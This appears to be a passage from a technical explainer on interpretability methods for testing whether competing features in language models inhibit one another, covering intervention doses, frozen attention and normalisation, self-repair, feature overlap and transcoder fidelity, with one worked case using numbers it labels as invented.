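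However, changing one feature is rarely enough to test for suppression. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed features for particular names from GPT-2 during the names task. Removing a single feature cut its name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet removing fifteen such features together still left the model right 98% of the time. If an experimenter lowers one baseball feature and sees no change in football, most of the model's representation of baseball may still be intact.

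### Measuring the rival

The main measurement is the change in B's lead over the control tokens $C$ when the experimenter lowers A:

$$I_{A\to B} = (z_B - \bar z_C)_{\text{A lowered}} - (z_B - \bar z_C)_{\text{normal}}$$

A positive value suggests that A had been suppressing B. B's probability can't show this, because it rises when A's logit falls even if no other logit changes. Ahmad and colleagues used raw logits for a similar reason.

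Counting how often the top word changes is too crude because it can miss large effects. In one of Jacopin's attempts to change a rhyme, replacing the whole vector at one position lowered the original top word by 9.72 logits but never produced the intended rhyme, because the gap to overcome was about 25 logits.

B's features need a separate measurement because A might lower B's logit without affecting them, as could be happening in the Jordan graph.

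Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, steering is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The effects beyond that edge are more informative. If A lowers a football feature, that feature's effects on later features and on the output should change as the graph predicts.

Their usual method also limits where a response can appear. It calculates the altered MLP outputs once, up to a chosen layer, and holds them fixed during the run. This partly or completely overwrites any effect one feature has on another within that range, so the range must end before the layers where the experimenter wants to see B respond.

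### Setting a natural dose

Switching a feature off can be a larger change than it seems. Ahmad and colleagues measure doses against a matched prompt, which here could be one with "tennis" in place of "baseball". If a baseball feature has activity $a(x)$ on the original prompt and $a(x')$ on the matched one, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

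At $\lambda = 1$ the feature keeps its original value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its value from the matched prompt. If those values are 3 and 1, setting the feature to zero is a dose of $\lambda = -2$, and setting it to −3, the negative of its original value, is a dose of $\lambda = -5$. Both settings lie outside the range between the two prompts' values.

Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were linear for doses between 1 and −1 but levelled off at more extreme doses. An experimenter who tried only extreme doses could mistake this levelling-off for a switch, so most doses should fall inside the natural range.

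### What each mechanism predicts

In all but the last column of the table, the experimenter lowers A's features wherever they are active in the early layers, including at the word "baseball". In the last column, the experimenter instead slightly increases A's strength at one layer and tracks the effect through the next few.

| Mechanism | B's later features when A falls | B's logit against controls when A falls | A when B falls | Effect with attention and normalisation frozen | After a small increase in A |
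|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared normalisation | No change | No change | No change | Still none | Increase doesn't grow |
| One-way inhibition from A to B | Rise | Rises | No change | Remains | B falls, with no return effect on A |
| Mutual inhibition | Rise | Rises | Rises | Remains in both directions | A's lead grows and B falls |
| Winner-take-all through mutual inhibition | Rise, and may overtake A's | Rises, most sharply near a tie | Rises if B was still active | Remains in both directions | Lead grows until one candidate is silent |
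| Routing | Rise at the last position, but not at the word "football" | Rises | Rises | Disappears once attention is frozen | Depends on where heads attend |
| Copy suppression | Little change | Stays the same, or falls if B is in the prompt | Stays the same, or falls if A is in the prompt | Disappears once attention is frozen | Lead shrinks |

The first row describes the output softmax. Lowering A may also shrink the final normalisation divisor, which can slightly widen the gaps between logits. If B leads the controls by 3.6 logits and the divisor falls by 2%, B's lead grows by about 0.07. Other tokens' leads grow in the same proportion, and freezing the divisor removes the effect.

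Attention routing is the look-alike closest to mutual inhibition, because each candidate gains when the other falls. Freezing attention distinguishes the two, but it also removes real inhibition that works by changing a later head's query, like the signal from the S-inhibition heads. A finer test steers features only inside the QK circuits of certain heads, as Kamath and colleagues did. They found that weakening "opposite" features on the query side made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand" when it had to give the opposite of "petit" in French.

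Copy suppression predicts the opposite change, in which lowering A's logit also lowers B's. The head in the earlier copy-suppression example splits a reduction of 1.5 logits between A and B. If A starts at 4 and B at 3, the head reduces them to 2.90 and 2.60. If the experimenter lowers A's starting logit to 2, the head attends more to B, and the results are 1.60 and 1.90. B's final logit has fallen by 0.70, whereas inhibition by A would have made it rise.

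The last column helps to identify winner-take-all. In the layered model described earlier, where each candidate subtracts 0.3 times its strength from the other, adding 0.1 to A leaves A 0.127 higher and B 0.093 lower after three layers. In a race, A stays 0.1 higher and B doesn't change. A's increase can also grow without inhibition if each layer amplifies strong candidates and weakens faint ones, which is one possible explanation of the mixed-country experiment, but adding to A still doesn't change B. A growing gap is therefore evidence of inhibition only if adding to A also lowers B.

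### A case with invented numbers

Suppose the experimenter runs the Sam prompts and gets these changes, in logits, in each rival's lead over the controls. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Football when baseball falls | Baseball when football falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| Normalisation frozen | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| Attention frozen | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Both frozen | +0.35 | 0.00 |

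With nothing frozen, the results look like mutual inhibition of roughly equal strength. But most of baseball's gain comes from attention and the rest from normalisation, whereas football keeps a gain of 0.35 when attention and normalisation are both frozen. If late football features also become more active while late baseball features don't respond to football, the best explanation is one-way inhibition from baseball to football, together with a shift in attention that affects both.

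Comparing doses helps show what form the inhibition takes. A football gain of about 0.17 at half the dose would fit a steady effect already present in normal operation. No gain at half the dose and 0.35 at the full dose would suggest a threshold. If every football gain also appeared for "tennis" before the experimenter subtracted the controls, lowering baseball would have helped sports in general instead of releasing football.

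### Self-repair and counterweights

Later components may partly restore A after the experimenter lowers it, making A's effect on B look too small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, and that late MLP layers lowered the leading token's score.

An experiment can control for compensation by holding possible backup heads at their original outputs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing GPT-2's three main name-mover heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits.

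They also checked whether the backups were responding to the removal of the name movers or to damage in general. They removed 16 other sets of three heads, each chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. A method that looked for heads whose importance grew after a removal ranked the known backups no better than chance in these cases, though it found them reliably when the name movers were removed. A test of inhibition needs a similar comparison, in which the experimenter does equal damage by changing features unrelated to baseball and checks that football doesn't respond.

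A component that opposes A can look like a rival even when A drives it. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Lowering A distinguishes the two, because a rival that A inhibits becomes more active, while a counterweight opposes A less.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that normalisation can also add to self-repair, because removing one component amplifies the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated a head and froze everything after it except the normalisation divisor. The model still recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference.

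The divisor's share of the effect varies between experiments. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, perhaps because they swapped activations between prompts instead of deleting them, and swapping need not shorten the vector. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing the divisors left about 80% of the backups' growth in importance and made the backups easier to distinguish from other heads. Measuring the divisor's share on each task therefore seems safer than assuming a value.

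### Steering that breaks the model

Large changes to a feature can damage unrelated processing. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed three features of the model Qwen3-1.7B, one at a time, at a very strong setting. Each suppression broke the model's explanation of how an engine works, so the breakdown gave no information about any particular feature. Automatic checks may also miss the damage. At one setting, the variety of words in the output fell to 46% of its normal level, but a detector for degenerate text flagged no outputs.

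A football response that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) provides a useful control. It pairs each feature under study with another from the same layer that is active on the same prompt and writes a vector within 5% of the same length, but has no clear relation to particular tokens. If removing this control feature raises football as much as removing the baseball feature does, the result isn't specific to baseball.

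### Features that overlap

The directions of two features are rarely perpendicular. Let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length 1 for baseball and football. Subtracting $\delta a$ from the residual stream changes its component along $b$ by

$$-\delta\,\langle a,b\rangle$$

With $\delta = 3$ and an overlap of −0.2, the football component rises by 0.6 before any later layer has processed the change. An overlap of +0.2 lowers it by 0.6 and could hide real inhibition.

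Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived an upper limit on the resulting error in the output. In their simplified linear model, the part of the limit that comes from intervening on feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k\neq j} \langle f_k, f_j\rangle^2$$

so doubling the dose makes this part four times as large. They then trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted them halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the model around them. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems didn't differ significantly between penalties. In one example, replacing a feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" turned Mike into Aquaman, and the model still worked out the right answer, 624. This makes cleaner interventions possible, but in a modified model that may no longer settle contests the way the original does.

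A simpler control leaves the model alone and removes the football component from the steering vector:

$$a_{\perp} = a - \langle a,b\rangle\, b$$

If lowering the baseball feature along $a_\perp$ still raises later football features, the effect must pass through some computation or through another direction that those features read. But this control can also remove real inhibition, because a baseball feature can inhibit a football feature by writing against the direction that the football feature reads. Running the experiment with and without this control shows how much of the effect depends on the overlap. Keeping the change within its natural range shows whether the model itself produces an effect of that size.

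### Common causes and joint interventions

The activities of two candidates can move in opposite directions because something else drives both. A mention of a bat might strengthen "baseball" and weaken "football", so their activities would be negatively correlated across prompts even if neither affected the other. An experiment can test this by lowering the activity of "baseball" directly while leaving the bat in the prompt. If the activity of "football" doesn't change, the correlation came from the common cause.

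This only works if the experimenter changes one candidate at a time. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes competition between a copying circuit and a reasoning circuit. On prompts the model got wrong, the researchers strengthened the reasoning features and weakened the copying features together, and found settings that produced the right answer. Both circuits evidently influence the output, but changing them together can't show whether one inhibits the other, just as the combined steering of two rhymes couldn't.

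### How closely the replacement model matches the original

Transcoders identify the features and measure their activity, so transcoder errors can affect the test even when the intervention is in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects, but this measure ignores signs, which matter most for inhibition.

They also made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model for a given prompt, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means only 64% of the squared length of one change lies along the direction of the other. If football's expected response is a small part of the total change, errors in the remaining 36% could easily hide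 it or reverse its sign.

These errors compound over later layers. The predicted sizes lose more accuracy than the predicted directions, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the replacement model's fixed normalisation divisors are the cause. This complicates a test of mutual inhibition, because a return effect takes at least two steps. A baseball feature has to weaken a football feature, and that weakening then has to affect a later baseball feature. The graph's prediction is less reliable for the second step than for the first.

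To rely less on one transcoder, an experimenter can repeat the measurements with another, or with probes trained separately for each sport. The change in the output logits is a further check because it comes directly from the original model.

### Do the prompts or the evaluation create the circuit?

A crossed pair of inhibitory connections might appear in one set of prompts and not in another even if the model uses the same mechanism on both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the words used to find it. The researchers had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of random words and varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, with three runs for each combination of model and word set.

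The circuits differed in their connections but performed similarly. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three runs on words of similar frequency. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test data as on its own. Connections found for only one word set improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In models larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five word sets accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

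Researchers can evaluate a circuit strictly, by keeping only the selected connections, or more loosely, by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five word sets, the looser evaluation raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be a poor test of a particular inhibitory connection, because it could keep that connection even if the search had not selected it.

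These circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so it isn't clear that graphs made of features vary as much. Still, the results are a reason to repeat the search with different names and sentence forms, keep the inhibitory edges that recur, and test those edges on new prompts. The choice of ablation also needs checking, because the connections for each word set had a small advantage on their own words when activations were replaced with those from altered prompts, but the advantage largely disappeared with zeros and wasn't significant with averages.

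Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules and confirmed that their method could tell the rules apart. The inhibition test could have a similar control, using one small transformer with known crossed inhibition and another whose candidates interact only through the output softmax. If the test gave the same result for both, a negative result in a large language model would be little evidence against crossed inhibition.

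### The measurement still missing

Published experiments cover many parts of this test. In the known-entity circuit, suppressing known-answer features made the "can't answer" features more active, which is the forward effect expected under one-way inhibition. Kamath and colleagues compared frozen and free attention, and Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. But the counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment come after the neurons they oppose, so it couldn't show an effect of the counterweights on those neurons.

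*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) intervened on both competing readings of garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a reading that later proves wrong. It removed the features that favoured each reading, one reading at a time, and then asked the model comprehension questions. Accuracy generally changed little, and the significant changes were mostly for a different type of sentence from the one in which the researchers had found the features. The experiment did not measure whether removing one reading's features made the other's more active, and accuracy alone can't show this.

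A broad search could look for such responses without choosing the rivals in advance. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* ablated 120 features one at a time in one of its cell biology models and recorded every feature in later layers. A version for language models could group features by candidate and look for pairs of groups where lowering either group raises the other.

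No published experiment appears to have filled the reverse-effect cell in the mutual-inhibition row. Doing so requires lowering each of two rival answers separately on the same prompts, with attention and normalisation frozen, and finding that the other's later features rise both times. The closest experiments tested only one direction, changed both answers together, or measured only the words the model produced.
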